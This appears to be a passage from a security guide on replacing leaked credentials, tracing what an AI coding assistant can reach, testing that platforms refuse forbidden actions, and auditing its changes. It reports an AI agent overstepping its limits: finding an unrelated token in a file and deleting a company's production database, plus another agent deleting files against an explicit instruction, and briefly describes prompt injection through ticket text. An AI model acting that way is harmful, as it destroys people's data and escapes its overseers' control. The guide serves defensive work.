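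Even experienced engineers can make mistakes when replacing credentials. In March 2025, a team at the internet company Cloudflare was replacing the credentials that one of the company's services used to reach its storage system. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the team created new credentials and kept the old ones to avoid downtime. But it installed the new ones on a development copy of the service instead of the live one, then deleted the old ones. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, customers could not save anything to the storage service, and about 35% of attempts to read from it failed. A check for recent use of the old credentials would have shown that the live service still depended on them.

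### One key and five services

Suppose an online craft market uses one key for its payment provider. The key lets a program charge cards, issue refunds, pay sellers and read customers' names and addresses. A developer accidentally puts it in a public repository, and the scanner reports it at 14:00 on Monday. The market's inventory lists four services that use the key, but there are five:

| Service | What it does with the key | When | In the inventory? |
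|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Charges customers | All day | Yes |
| Support tool | Issues refunds | Office hours | Yes |
| Memberships | Charges monthly fees | 06:00 every day | Yes |
| Finance screen | Reads the day's takings | Every hour | Yes |
| Seller payouts | Pays 600 sellers | 18:00 on Fridays | No |

If the team revokes the key at once, the checkout stops immediately. The market normally takes 90 orders an hour, so it misses about 30 if installing a new key there takes 20 minutes. By 17:00 all four listed services work again, and the team closes the ticket. On Friday evening the payout program fails, and 600 sellers go unpaid over the weekend.

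**If the team waits,** it can move the four services to a new key on Monday without an interruption and leave the old key active. From Tuesday to Thursday, it sees no use of the old key. On Friday at 18:00, a request from an unfamiliar server leads the engineers to the payout program, and they move it and revoke the old key. No service has failed, but anyone who copied the key on Monday has had at least 100 hours to use it. A thief could download the customer list in minutes, and revoking the key later would not recover it.

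The payment provider's log might have shown on Monday that the payout program used the key, because it would include the previous Friday's payouts. An assistant could search that log quickly if somebody gave it an export without the key. But some issuers show only when a key was last used, and the checkout uses the key so often that the payout program's earlier use would not appear. NHIMG says human approval alone is not enough when nobody has ever listed such connections between machines.

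As a middle course, the team could issue a new key, install it in the checkout first and revoke the old key at 14:30. The checkout would keep running, and the other listed services would be down only for the afternoon. The team would have until Friday to find any user of the key that the inventory omits, though it may not know that one exists.

### Who should decide when to revoke

Published advice differs on the order. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* tells the reader to plan the replacement but not to revoke anything yet, and to ask first what would break. GitGuardian's *Remediation overview* gives a much faster timetable for high-risk secrets in public places. It allows two to five minutes for an assessment, then five to ten minutes to revoke the key, issue a new one and update critical systems. The remaining applications are updated after that.

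Either order can be right, depending on the costs and the chance of theft. Suppose the craft market expects immediate revocation to cost €5,000 in lost orders and late payouts, and theft of the customer list to cost €250,000. Revoking at once is cheaper if the chance of theft during the wait is above 2% (5,000 ÷ 250,000). The chance is probably higher than that for a payment key in a public repository, but it may well be lower for a key in a private repository that ten employees can read.

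Leaked secrets can lead to very large losses. Demir and colleagues recall that attackers found an Amazon key in code on GitHub in 2016 and used it to reach the data of 57 million Uber users. One key can also give access to far more than its owner expects. The 119 working GitHub keys in their study gave access to 9,720 repositories, and a single key accounted for 3,496 of them.

The two losses usually fall on different people. The head of sales answers for the lost orders and the privacy officer for the stolen data, so each has a reason to prefer a different sequence of steps. The decision should go to someone with authority over both risks, such as an incident manager whom the directors have authorised to stop the checkout. An assistant can estimate the orders at risk and list the known users of the key, but it can't accept either loss on the company's behalf. For important shared keys, the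 company can record the decision in advance so the engineer on call doesn't have to find a director at night.

A company can't always choose when a leaked key stops working. GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* describes a programme that notifies issuers when certain types of key appear in public repositories. The issuer can then revoke the key immediately, whether or not its customer has a replacement ready. A team that plans to delay replacing a leaked key should therefore prepare for it to stop working before the planned date.

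### How a secret reaches the model

An assistant can expose a secret just by reading it, as with the database password in the file with the SQL injection. Even if the secret isn't in the code, a colleague may have pasted the key into the ticket to show which one leaked, or a failing program may have printed it in an error message. If the assistant sends that text to an outside model, it leaks the secret again.

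*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists places where copies of an API key can end up: the conversation history, logs, the assistant's long-term memory, the code it writes and its error reports. Most of these are meant to store text and make it easy to find again. An attacker who later hides instructions in a document may be able to make the assistant repeat or use the key.

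If an assistant has already seen a live secret, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends first stopping the task and revoking or replacing the secret. The team then saves the transcript as a record of what leaked, restricting access because it also contains the secret. Next, the team traces the secret through the provider's logs, the target system's logs and the repository history before deleting the copies. A team that deletes the transcript first may lose its best record of where the secret went.

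#### Redaction

Redaction replaces the secret with a placeholder before the text reaches the model. In a ticket, for example, the key might be replaced with "payment key, line 12 of `settings.py`". That description is often all the assistant needs to explain the leak or draft a change to the code. An ordinary script can search for other copies of the real value and give the assistant only the names of the files.

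Redaction software has to recognise a secret before it can remove it. Many keys have a distinctive format, but a password such as `autumn-harbour` looks like ordinary text. In Demir and colleagues' study, about a third of the exposed keys were encoded in a form that any program can reverse but a simple text search would miss. A broader search could remove much of the harmless text that the assistant needs. The pattern for GitHub keys matched 1.9 million strings on the websites, of which 119 were working keys.

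Program output needs the same treatment as files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an assistant. It points out that when a program prints a credential, the credential can enter the model's context, and that existing secret detectors do not cover this route. The handbook for Claude Code suggests a safe test. The user puts a made-up secret in a file, forbids the assistant to read it, and then asks the assistant to run a script that prints the file. The user runs the test first without the sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach, and then with it.

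#### References to a vault

With a vault reference, the assistant names the connection it needs, such as "GitHub", and never receives the key. A separate trusted program adds the key to the request and sends it only to the address on record. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault of this type made by their own company. Their test program made an authenticated request to GitHub but could not find the key in its own settings or in the usual files. The key also did not reach any of the unrelated websites they tried. All 16 checks gave the expected security result.

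The test was small and did not cover redirects, where a website forwards a request to another address. One of the two connections failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. More importantly, a vault does not reduce what a key can do. If the key can delete repositories, an assistant with a reference to it may be able to delete them too. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from excessive permissions at 20 without the vault and 15 with it, on their own scale, which runs to 25.

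A vault also can't hide a key that is already in the file the assistant has to repair. Revoking a leaked key before the assistant opens the file is more dependable. Once the issuer rejects the old key, the assistant can read the file without exposing anything useful, provided the file contains no other secrets.

### What GitLab and GitHub offer for secret alerts

GitLab's 2026 planning page for its group-wide triage and repair feature lists automatic repair of detected secrets as "explicitly not on the roadmap." The feature does include an AI check for false alarms in secret detection, which customers can only turn on or off. A team should find out what text that check sends to the model before turning it on, because some of the suspected secrets will be real.

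GitHub lets security managers group alerts into campaigns with a deadline. The comparison table in GitHub's *About security campaigns* lists Copilot Autofix as the automatic repair for code alerts and lists none for secret alerts. Yet according to the same page, managers can assign both types of alert to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's AI assistant, which then generates pull requests with fixes. GitHub's *Fixing alerts in a security campaign* adds the condition that an autofix must already exist for the alert, which would seem to rule out secret alerts. A team can check what its version allows by trying to assign an alert for a revoked key to Copilot in a test repository.

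Even if the assignment works, it produces only a change to code. GitHub says Copilot cloud agent makes its changes on a branch, from which the user can create a pull request. For the craft market, that pull request could replace the key written in the code with a request to the vault, but it could not make the payment provider refuse the old key, give the payout program a new one or delete the copies on strangers' computers. If a developer merged the pull request before anyone put the new key in the vault, the checkout would start without a key and take no payments.

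The person who closes the alert needs evidence from the issuer that the key no longer works, as well as a merged pull request. GitHub can test some types of key by sending a harmless request to the service that issued them. A refusal is good evidence that the key no longer works. If the connection fails, the test is inconclusive and the team should treat the key as live.

Assignment also changes who can see the secret. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning alert assignees, security campaigns are generally available* (2025), an assignee who could not previously view the alert can view and edit it until someone removes the assignment. GitHub's *Enterprise governance and policy improvements for secret scanning* (2025) added permission to resolve the alert. A developer who receives the craft market's alert could copy the payment key and keep it after the assignment ends, or close the alert while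 the key still works. GitHub describes these rights for users, so a team that assigns alerts to Copilot should check separately what Copilot can see.

Using assistants to prevent leaks is more straightforward. GitHub (2026) lets compatible AI coding assistants scan code for secrets before they commit it or open a pull request. This reduces new leaks but doesn't secure a key that has already leaked.

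### Which secrets to admit earlier

The company with the invented backlog excluded all 140 secrets tickets because it didn't know which secrets were shared. It can start sorting them by checking which keys still work. Of the 1,515 Amazon keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites, only 283 still worked. The proportion in a company's own code may be very different, but the check takes little effort, and if a key no longer works, the company only has to change the code.

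| Secret | What the assistant may do at first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Key that the issuer already refuses | Propose the code change | A copy of the key gives no access |
| Test key that expires within a day and has one known user | Propose the code change after a person has checked the key's permissions | The exposure ends soon, and only one service has to change |
| Live key with one known user | Explain and draft, with the key redacted | A mistake stops a live service |
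| Live key that several services share | Explain and draft, with the key redacted | The list of users may be incomplete |
| Signing or encryption key | Nothing | Replacement affects software or data that already exists |
| Password for an emergency account | Nothing | It may be the only way in when normal logins fail |

The first two types still have to pass the four eligibility questions. The word "test" in a key's name is weak evidence that the key is only for testing, because developers sometimes copy a live key into a test program to save time. The owner should ask the issuer which account the key belongs to and what the key can do.

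A signing key proves that a file came from a particular company. Suppose a company signs the updates for its accounting program, and the copies on customers' computers accept only updates with that signature. If the company switches to a new key without warning, those copies will reject the next update, including one that fixes a security flaw. The company first has to send an update, signed with the old key, that makes the program accept the new one. In the meantime, an attacker who already has the old key can sign a false update.

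Deleting an encryption key can make data permanently unreadable. A new key protects new data, but last year's backups can only be read with the old one. If an assistant deletes the old key to close a ticket, the live service may run normally for months before someone needs a backup and can't read it. An engineer has to either re-encrypt the old backups with the new key or keep the old key in a restricted place for as long as the company needs those backups.

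## How to check what the assistant is able to do

In April 2026, an AI coding assistant working on a routine task in a test environment deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Nobody had asked it to delete anything or deliberately given it a key to the live systems, but it found one in a file.

### The PocketOS deletion

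The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes these steps:

1. The assistant was working in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login or key was not the one a system expected.
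2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.
3. For this it needed a token, a key that authorises requests to Railway's API (the interface through which programs send commands). It found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent one delete command with that token. The volume held the production database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

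Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

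Railway published its account four days after Crane's post, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company confirmed that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that the API deleted volumes at once, while customers who deleted one through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The same gap had affected at least one other customer, who lost data on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains to that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

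The two accounts conflict on whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because these limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab does not claim that they restrict what it can do there. A token limited to PocketOS's production project might still have allowed the database to be deleted.

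Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the company continued on the three-month-old backup, with significant gaps. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that it was restored "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions only "a more recent backup", which might not include the last bookings before the deletion. A week later, Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) still reported a restoration from the old backup, alongside Railway's statement that it had restored the data. Most likely, PocketOS ran on the old backup over the weekend and got its newer data back on Monday, though the firm claim that all of it was recovered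 comes from Railway.

The task was not a security ticket, but it would have looked harmless under almost any eligibility rule because nothing in it concerned production. A second check on the changed files wouldn't have caught the deletion, because the assistant deleted the volume with a direct command, not through a pull request. The task was dangerous because of the permissions the assistant could reach.

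A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that the customer's AI "was granted" a token with full permissions. According to Information Age, Crane answered similar criticism with "Didn't give it access, it found it". The difference hardly matters for a security check, because the team has to look for both the permissions it gave the assistant and the ones the assistant could find.

### The assistant's own account

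The check starts with an account that only the assistant uses. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each AI agent, with a stated purpose and a named human owner, but the Cloud Security Alliance notes that agents often run on shared credentials or on the access of whoever set them up. If an assistant works through a developer's account, it can do everything she can, including approving pull requests, and the team can't restrict the assistant without restricting her.

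The owner needs a quick way to shut the account down. On some systems, disabling an account doesn't cancel the tokens it already holds, so Microsoft advises teams to practise the shutdown. The owner can start a harmless task, disable the account halfway through and see whether the next request fails.

The team then lists the account's permissions on each system it can log in to, such as the code platform, the ticket tracker and the cloud account. The name of a role isn't enough, because "developer" may include permission to merge in one project but not in another. Roles also tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants the agent to fix what it finds, and adds more write access than the fixes require.

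A separate account alone would not have protected PocketOS. Railway's API accepted the request because the token was valid, regardless of which program sent it. The team therefore also has to find every other credential the assistant can reach.

### How to trace effective permissions

Effective permissions are everything an identity can do, including through inherited roles and credentials it can find. The team traces them by following each permission to whatever it gives access to, and should look in at least four places.

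**Roles and groups.** An account inherits the permissions of its groups, and one group can belong to another. Some roles also let an account switch to a more powerful role, so the team has to list that second role's permissions too.

**Pipeline variables** are values, often passwords or keys, that the code platform supplies to automated jobs. On many platforms, pushing a change to a branch starts a job that follows the branch's own copy of the pipeline file. An assistant that can only push to a branch may therefore be able to rewrite the job's instructions and have them run with the job's credentials before anyone reviews the change. Library updates add another risk because installing a library can run its maintainers' code. If the job that tests SheetReader holds a deployment key, a malicious release of SheetReader could copy the key.

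To find the credentials the assistant can read, an engineer logs in to the assistant's account on the machine where it runs. She searches the files it can open, the environment variables and any logins saved by command-line tools. She shouldn't ask the assistant to do this, because the search could send live secrets to the model. She then checks with the issuer what each credential allows, since it may allow more than it was created for, as Crane's token for web addresses did.

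Assistants often use plug-ins that have their own credentials for other systems. Microsoft warns that access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk when each system is considered separately but allow much more in combination. For example, an assistant that can read private code and comment on a public ticket can publish the code, although publishing isn't listed in either permission.

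Each new credential may lead to others, so the team repeats the search from there. A branch might lead to a pipeline job, the job to a deployment key, the key to a production server, and the server to the password for the customer database. The team can stop when it finds nothing new.

### What an assistant for dependency updates needs

Suppose a company lets its assistant propose small library updates for the expenses application and nothing else. The check finds eight things the assistant can do:

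| What it can do | Where the ability comes from | Needed? | Change | Action the platform should then refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application's code and library alerts | Its own account | Yes | None | None |
| Push to branches and open pull requests | Its own account | Yes | Allow only branches for library updates | Push to the main branch |
| Download files from any website | Its machine's network access | In part | Allow only the code platform and the approved library source | Connect to another website |
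| Merge pull requests | The developers' group | No | Remove the account from the group | Merge an unapproved change |
| Edit the pipeline file | Its permission to push | No | Reject its pushes that change this file | Push a new comment in the file |
| Deploy to production | A key in a pipeline variable | No | Supply the key only to jobs on the main branch | Read the variable from an update branch |
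| Delete cloud storage | A token in a developer's home folder | No | Run the assistant where it can't open that folder | Open the folder |
| Read the payroll repository | Default access for all accounts | No | Remove the default access | Open the repository |

Only two of the eight abilities both come directly from the assistant's account and are fully necessary. A manager who checked only the account would have missed the two abilities that could do the most damage, which come from the deployment key and the cloud token.

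The simplest remedy for the token in the home folder is to move the assistant off the developer's laptop. Czarniak recommends running agents in containers, which are isolated environments that hold only the files and programs a task needs. The developer should still revoke the token if nobody uses it, because another program on the laptop could find it.

After removing each permission, the team runs an ordinary library update to check that the assistant can still do its job. If the update fails, the engineer should add back only the missing permission, even if she is busy and tempted to restore the whole role. Microsoft says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant broad administrator roles to get a pilot project moving and never reduce them.

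The company should create a separate role for each type of ticket it later allows the assistant to handle. Suppose fixes for SQL injection require access to a test database. If the company adds this access to the existing role, the assistant will also have it when updating a library, a task that doesn't need it.

### How to test that the platform refuses

A list of removed permissions shows which actions the team intended to block. To find out whether the platform blocks them, an engineer has to attempt each one in a test copy of the systems.

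She should send the requests from a script that uses the assistant's account and runs on the assistant's machine. If she asks the assistant itself to delete a database and it declines, she still doesn't know whether its account has permission to delete it. The assistant might try the deletion next week as a step in another task.

Each test needs a comparison. Suppose the script tries to merge an unapproved pull request and gets an error. The cause may be the missing permission, but it may also be a misspelt project name or an expired token. The engineer repeats the request from an account that is allowed to merge. If that succeeds and the assistant's request fails with a message about permissions, the missing permission probably caused the error. She also checks that the assistant's request didn't change the main branch, since some systems report an error after carrying out part of a request.

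An assistant may be able to perform the same action in several ways. At Railway, a test on the website would have been misleading, because the website delayed deletions and the API did not. Railway now documents a command for deleting a volume's files that will not run when an AI agent calls it. This helps prevent accidents, but the assistant at PocketOS sent its request directly to the API instead of using the command-line tool. A team that relies on such a command also has to test the API.

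If an assistant has ten forbidden actions and each can be tried by three routes (website, command-line tool and API), the script has to make 30 attempts and 30 comparisons. It can finish in minutes, so the team can run it often. The list of forbidden actions should include ones that don't touch code, such as dismissing an alert, approving a pull request or adding the assistant's account to a group.

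The test copy can be dangerous. In its explanation for Crane after the deletion, the assistant said it had assumed that a deletion in staging would affect only staging. A test script written on the same assumption could cause the same accident, so the test copy should be in a separate account with invented data. Before the first deletion test, the engineer uses the test credentials to check whether she can see a live system. If she can, she should stop and separate the two accounts.

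The copy must also have the same roles, groups and branch rules as the live systems. Test environments often have looser permissions, and an engineer can fix a permission there but forget to fix it in the live systems. Before testing, the script can compare the two sets of rules and report any differences. A safe extra test on the live systems is to create an empty repository or storage volume, confirm that nothing depends on it, and attempt the forbidden action there.

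### Three further controls and their limits

Even a permission the assistant needs can cause harm if it is used at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Three common controls reduce this risk.

#### Short-lived tokens

Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review. When the SheetReader ticket passes the eligibility rule, a trusted service might issue a one-hour token that can push to that update's branch. If a platform can't limit a token to one branch, the team can block the assistant's account from the others.

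Short-lived tokens mainly protect against old keys left in forgotten files. Railway's account of its repair, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If the token had expired an hour after Crane last changed a web address, it would probably have been useless by the time the assistant found it.

But at nine seconds per deletion, an assistant with a powerful token could still delete 400 volumes in an hour. A short token life also doesn't help if the assistant can renew the token at any time. The service that issues tokens is itself privileged infrastructure, because anyone who controls it can issue a token for any repository.

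Railway offers a connection for AI tools that works on this principle. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool may reach, and the tool receives a short-lived token that it doesn't store on disk. Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the connection's fixed set of actions prevents an agent from going rogue through it. An agent can still use a permitted action on the wrong service, and it can bypass the connection if an old token is still in a file on the same machine.

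#### Separate accounts for proposing and approving

The account that opens a pull request should not be able to approve or merge it. The platform can enforce this by requiring approval from a person in a named group and keeping the assistant out of that group.

The team should test whether an approval still counts after the branch changes. Suppose a reviewer approves the SheetReader update at 11:00 and the assistant pushes another change to the same branch at 11:05. If the platform keeps the approval, the assistant can get a change merged that nobody has read. Most code platforms can cancel an approval when the branch changes, but someone may have to turn this setting on.

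This control covers only changes that go through a pull request. It wouldn't have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. It also can't stop a pipeline job that runs before the review, and it depends on a reviewer who understands the change.

#### Approval for a single high-impact action

Some actions should require approval each time, even when the account generally has permission. Microsoft gives deletion, data export and permission changes as examples. After losing his database, Crane called for confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. Typing the name is the weakest option because an assistant that can send a delete command can also type a name. A message to a person's phone is better, provided the assistant can't read it through another tool.

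The approval should cover one action on one named resource and expire soon afterwards. The platform, not the assistant, should describe that action. At PocketOS, an assistant might have described the action as deleting a staging volume, and a tired engineer might well have approved it. A description from the platform could have shown that the volume held the production database.

A series of small actions can do serious harm without triggering an approval request. An assistant that must ask before it deletes a table might instead overwrite every row. People also skim approval requests when they are frequent, as they do with proposals for production changes.

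A delay before deletion helps when the approval fails. Railway now keeps volumes for 48 hours after a deletion through the API. That would have saved PocketOS's data, because its customers noticed the loss the next morning. But if people use a system only on weekdays, a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, before anyone returned to work. The delay also doesn't help if the assistant overwrites data or copies it elsewhere.

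### Why written instructions do not count as a limit

PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions. Crane cites both Cursor's built-in instructions and the rules his company had added for the project, and concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the set of instructions that a language model receives with every task.

The model produces each command from text that includes its instructions, the ticket, the code and any error messages. An instruction makes some commands less likely, but how much less depends on the rest of that text. A permission check, by contrast, happens outside the model, after it has produced the command. If the account lacks permission to delete volumes, the platform rejects the request regardless of what text the model was given.

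The wording of a rule can also leave gaps. The rule the assistant quoted to Crane after the deletion prohibits destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Most people would understand that the rule was meant to cover the volume too, but the team can't be sure a model will apply it that way. Adding "or storage volumes" would close this gap but leave others.

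The assistant's written "confession", which drew much of the press attention, is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Crane asked for it afterwards, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match the process that produced the command. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence, and they also point to repairs that a team can test.

Crane argues that a better model was not the solution, since PocketOS was already using the one he considered the best on the market. Newer models may well follow instructions more reliably, but a model that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time would still break it about twice a year if the rule mattered in 2,000 situations a year. That may be acceptable for a rule about naming branches but not for one about deleting databases.

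#### Text that misdirects the assistant

An assistant that works on tickets reads text from many people. Attackers can hide instructions in that text (prompt injection), but text can also mislead the assistant by accident. For example, a ticket might include a note that a colleague wrote for an engineer two years ago, "restart the production database if this fails again". The assistant may treat the note as part of its own task.

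Filters catch some of this text, and telling the assistant to ignore instructions in tickets may help. Neither is certain to work, because the model may mistake information for an instruction. When checking permissions, the team should assume that the assistant will eventually attempt any action its account permits. If the account can't restart the database, the note in the old ticket can cause at most a failed request.

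#### Limits that exist only in the product description

Teams should also test the restrictions that a vendor advertises, and rely on a "read-only" setting only after an attempt to write has failed. According to Crane, Cursor marketed its planning mode as limiting agents to read-only work until the user approves. He writes that in December 2025 an agent deleted files after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and that a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

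Written instructions are still useful for telling the assistant which tests to run and how to describe its fix. One of the most useful is to stop the first time an action is denied and hand the ticket to a person. The PocketOS deletion began when a credential didn't work and the assistant looked for another way, and stricter permissions will block the assistant more often. The team should write this instruction, then test the permissions as though the assistant will ignore it.

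### When the assistant passes and when to repeat the check

The assistant passes for a given type of ticket if the team can confirm all of the following:

- Each of the assistant's effective permissions is necessary for that type of ticket.
- The platform refuses every forbidden action by every known route.
- The assistant can still complete an ordinary ticket of that type.
- Disabling its account stops it, including any tokens it already holds.

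An account fails the check if one forbidden action succeeds, even if the other 29 attempts are refused. An unclear result also counts as a failure until someone explains it. In the meantime, the assistant may still explain findings or draft fixes for a person to copy, if it can do so without that account.

A pass applies only to the systems and permissions that the team tested. Microsoft advises organisations to require fresh approval when an agent's workflow changes materially. The team should repeat the check after any of these events:

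- The organisation admits a new type of ticket or a higher level of involvement.
- Someone changes the assistant's roles, or the permissions of a group it belongs to.
- Someone adds a credential to the pipeline or to the machine where the assistant runs.
- The team adds or updates a plug-in. Czarniak warns that a harmless plug-in can later receive a malicious update without the user noticing.
- The vendor changes the model or the product. An update may add new tools, and a new model may try routes that the old one never used.
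- The hosting company or code platform changes its permissions or its API.
- The assistant does something that the last check suggested was impossible.

The team won't hear about all of these changes. For example, a colleague who adds one group to another may not know that the assistant belongs to the first. A sensible schedule is to run the refusal script every night and trace the effective permissions again every three months. The script detects when a known forbidden action has become possible, but only a new trace is likely to find a token that someone recently saved in a file.

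If a nightly test fails, the team should disable the account first and then look for the cause. It also has to find out whether the assistant has used the permission since the last successful test, which requires reliable records of what the assistant did.

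## How to check that the audit trail is complete

Even thousands of log entries may not show whether the assistant used a permission it shouldn't have had, because the entries may not be linked to one another or the relevant one may be missing. A team can check for both problems before an incident.

### What the record of one fix must connect

Suppose the SheetReader update goes live on a Tuesday, and on Friday the finance team notices that claims are in the wrong month. An investigator needs ten things from the records:

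| Item in the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Finding | Why did anyone change this code? |
| Eligibility decision and rule version | Did the rule in force that day allow the assistant to work on the ticket? |
| Model version | Which other fixes came from the same model? |
| Material the assistant read | Did a misleading text or a live secret reach the model? |
| Actions and credentials | What else did the assistant do or try, and which keys should the team revoke? |
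| Change | Which lines are different, and what was there before? |
| Test results | Did any test cover the part that failed? |
| Approver | Who accepted the change, and which version did that person see? |
| Deployment | When did the fault reach users, and on which servers? |
| Re-scan | Did the fix remove the flaw, so that a rollback would bring it back? |

Czarniak names three of these as necessary: the model version, the test results and the engineer who approved the merge. They show that a fix went through the proper steps, but the investigator couldn't tell from them whether the assistant had also opened a customer file or used a deployment key.

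Each entry has to give the exact version of the model that wrote the fix, because vendors can update a model without changing its name. Czarniak recommends that organisations pin a frozen release for this reason. The entry also has to give the version of the eligibility rule that applied at the time, because the rule can change too. If the company excluded spreadsheet libraries on 1 June and the assistant updated SheetReader on 28 May, anyone who compares the fix with the current rule will wrongly conclude that it broke the rule.

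The ten items are usually in several systems, so they need shared identifiers. Microsoft recommends correlation IDs, reference numbers that follow a task from the assistant to each tool and then to the system the tool changes. It also recommends that each entry include the role the assistant used, that role's scope and the user the assistant acted for. Microsoft considers a log of only the model's replies useless for an investigation, because a reply such as "I updated the library" doesn't show which commands ran.

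For code, Git calculates an identifier for each commit (a saved set of changes) from its contents. If the tests ran on commit `a41c` and the developer merged `b7e2`, nobody has tested the merged code. Some platforms combine several commits when merging and give the result a new identifier. The record must then include both the identifier of the tested commit and the new one.

When a direct command changes a setting, there may be no earlier version to compare it with. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, recommends time-stamping every command and recording the system's state before and after each one.

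### Reconstruction: rebuild a closed ticket from the records

In a reconstruction test, an engineer from another team receives the number of a closed ticket and read-only access to the records. She is not allowed to question anyone who worked on the fix. She answers the ten questions in writing and notes which record supports each answer. The people who handled the ticket then check her answers. A question she can't answer points to a missing record. A wrong answer is more worrying, because it means the records would mislead an investigator too.

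Suppose she draws the thumbnail fix from the photo site. She finds the alert, the pull request and the approval within minutes, but the test log contains only the word "passed". She can't tell whether anyone uploaded the picture with the malicious name or only the ordinary one. The developers remember running both tests, but the log doesn't show that they did. Storing the name and result of each test, along with the commit it ran on, would fix this.

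Someone outside the team should choose the tickets at random, since a team that chooses its own will probably pick tidy ones. If a tenth of all tickets have a gap, a random sample of 10 has about a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance.

At least one ticket should be nearly a year old. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) requires organisations that handle payment cards to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. A company may meet that requirement for its servers while its code platform deletes test output after 90 days. An old ticket would then have an approver but no test results.

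PCI DSS assessors pick recent changes to live systems and trace each one back to its change documents. A test that starts from tickets can't find a change that never had a ticket.

### Reconciliation: match every change in both directions

Reconciliation checks every change rather than a sample. A script compares the platform's log of changes with the assistant's records, looking for changes without a record and records without a change. The two lists have to come from separate systems, because if the assistant's own software produces both, one fault can remove the same entry from each.

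Suppose a company's code platform logged 412 changes under the assistant's identity in one month, including pushes, comments and alert status updates. The script matches 405 of them (98.3%) to an assistant record, leaving seven unexplained.

A 98.3% match rate can be misleading because the seven unmatched changes are not a random sample of the assistant's work. An ordinary fix creates an entry in both systems, but only the platform has an entry if a thief uses the assistant's token or the assistant's actions bypass its logging. The changes the company most needs to know about are therefore likely to be among the unmatched ones. The rate also rises with volume: if the assistant made ten times as many changes and seven were still unmatched, it would be 99.8%, though the company would have just as many changes to worry about.

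The company investigates all seven:

| Changes | What the company finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The logging service was down for 12 minutes, though the pull requests and test results exist | Rebuilds the records and makes the assistant stop whenever logging stops |
| 2 | A developer copied the assistant's token to her laptop and used it on a Saturday | Replaces the token and reviews both changes as hers |
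| 1 | An old copy of the assistant was still running on a forgotten server | Shuts the copy down and revokes its token |
| 1 | Someone dismissed a security alert at 02:14 from an address nobody recognises | Disables the account and opens a security incident |

After the first six, the company can account for 411 of the 412 changes, or 99.8%. The trail still fails, because an intruder who wanted a vulnerability to stay open may have made the last change. The trail passes only when every change is explained, and a team should set a deadline for this, such as two working days. Explaining a change doesn't excuse it, so although the developer's two changes now have a known cause, she still shouldn't have had the token.

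Matching in the other direction can reveal changes that the assistant's software recorded but the platform didn't log under the assistant's identity. Suppose there are four of these among 409 recorded changes. The platform may have refused the requests, or it may not log that type of action. The assistant may also have used someone else's credential, as at PocketOS, and a search limited to its own account could miss the change. So the script should also collect changes that came from the machine where the assistant runs, whichever account made them.

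The script should match entries by identifier and use each record only once. If it instead pairs any two entries less than five minutes apart, it may match an intruder's change with the record of a legitimate one when many changes are being made. A correct match shows only that both systems recorded the same change, which may still have been a mistake or outside the ticket's scope.

### Common faults in the records

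**People use the assistant's account.** The developer with the copied token is an example. Several assistants may also share one secret, which Microsoft warns erases accountability and makes revocation slow and incomplete. To find such sharing, a team can search for activity under the assistant's account from other machines, or while the assistant was switched off.

**The person who started the task approves it.** A developer asks the assistant to fix a ticket and then approves the pull request. The platform records two identities, the assistant's and the developer's, but only one person has thought about the change. PCI DSS requires manual code reviews to be done by someone other than the author, but it doesn't settle who the author is when an assistant wrote the code at a developer's request. It is safer to treat the developer as the author. A script can then report every ticket where the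 requester and the approver are the same person, but only if the record has an "on behalf of" field that identifies the requester.

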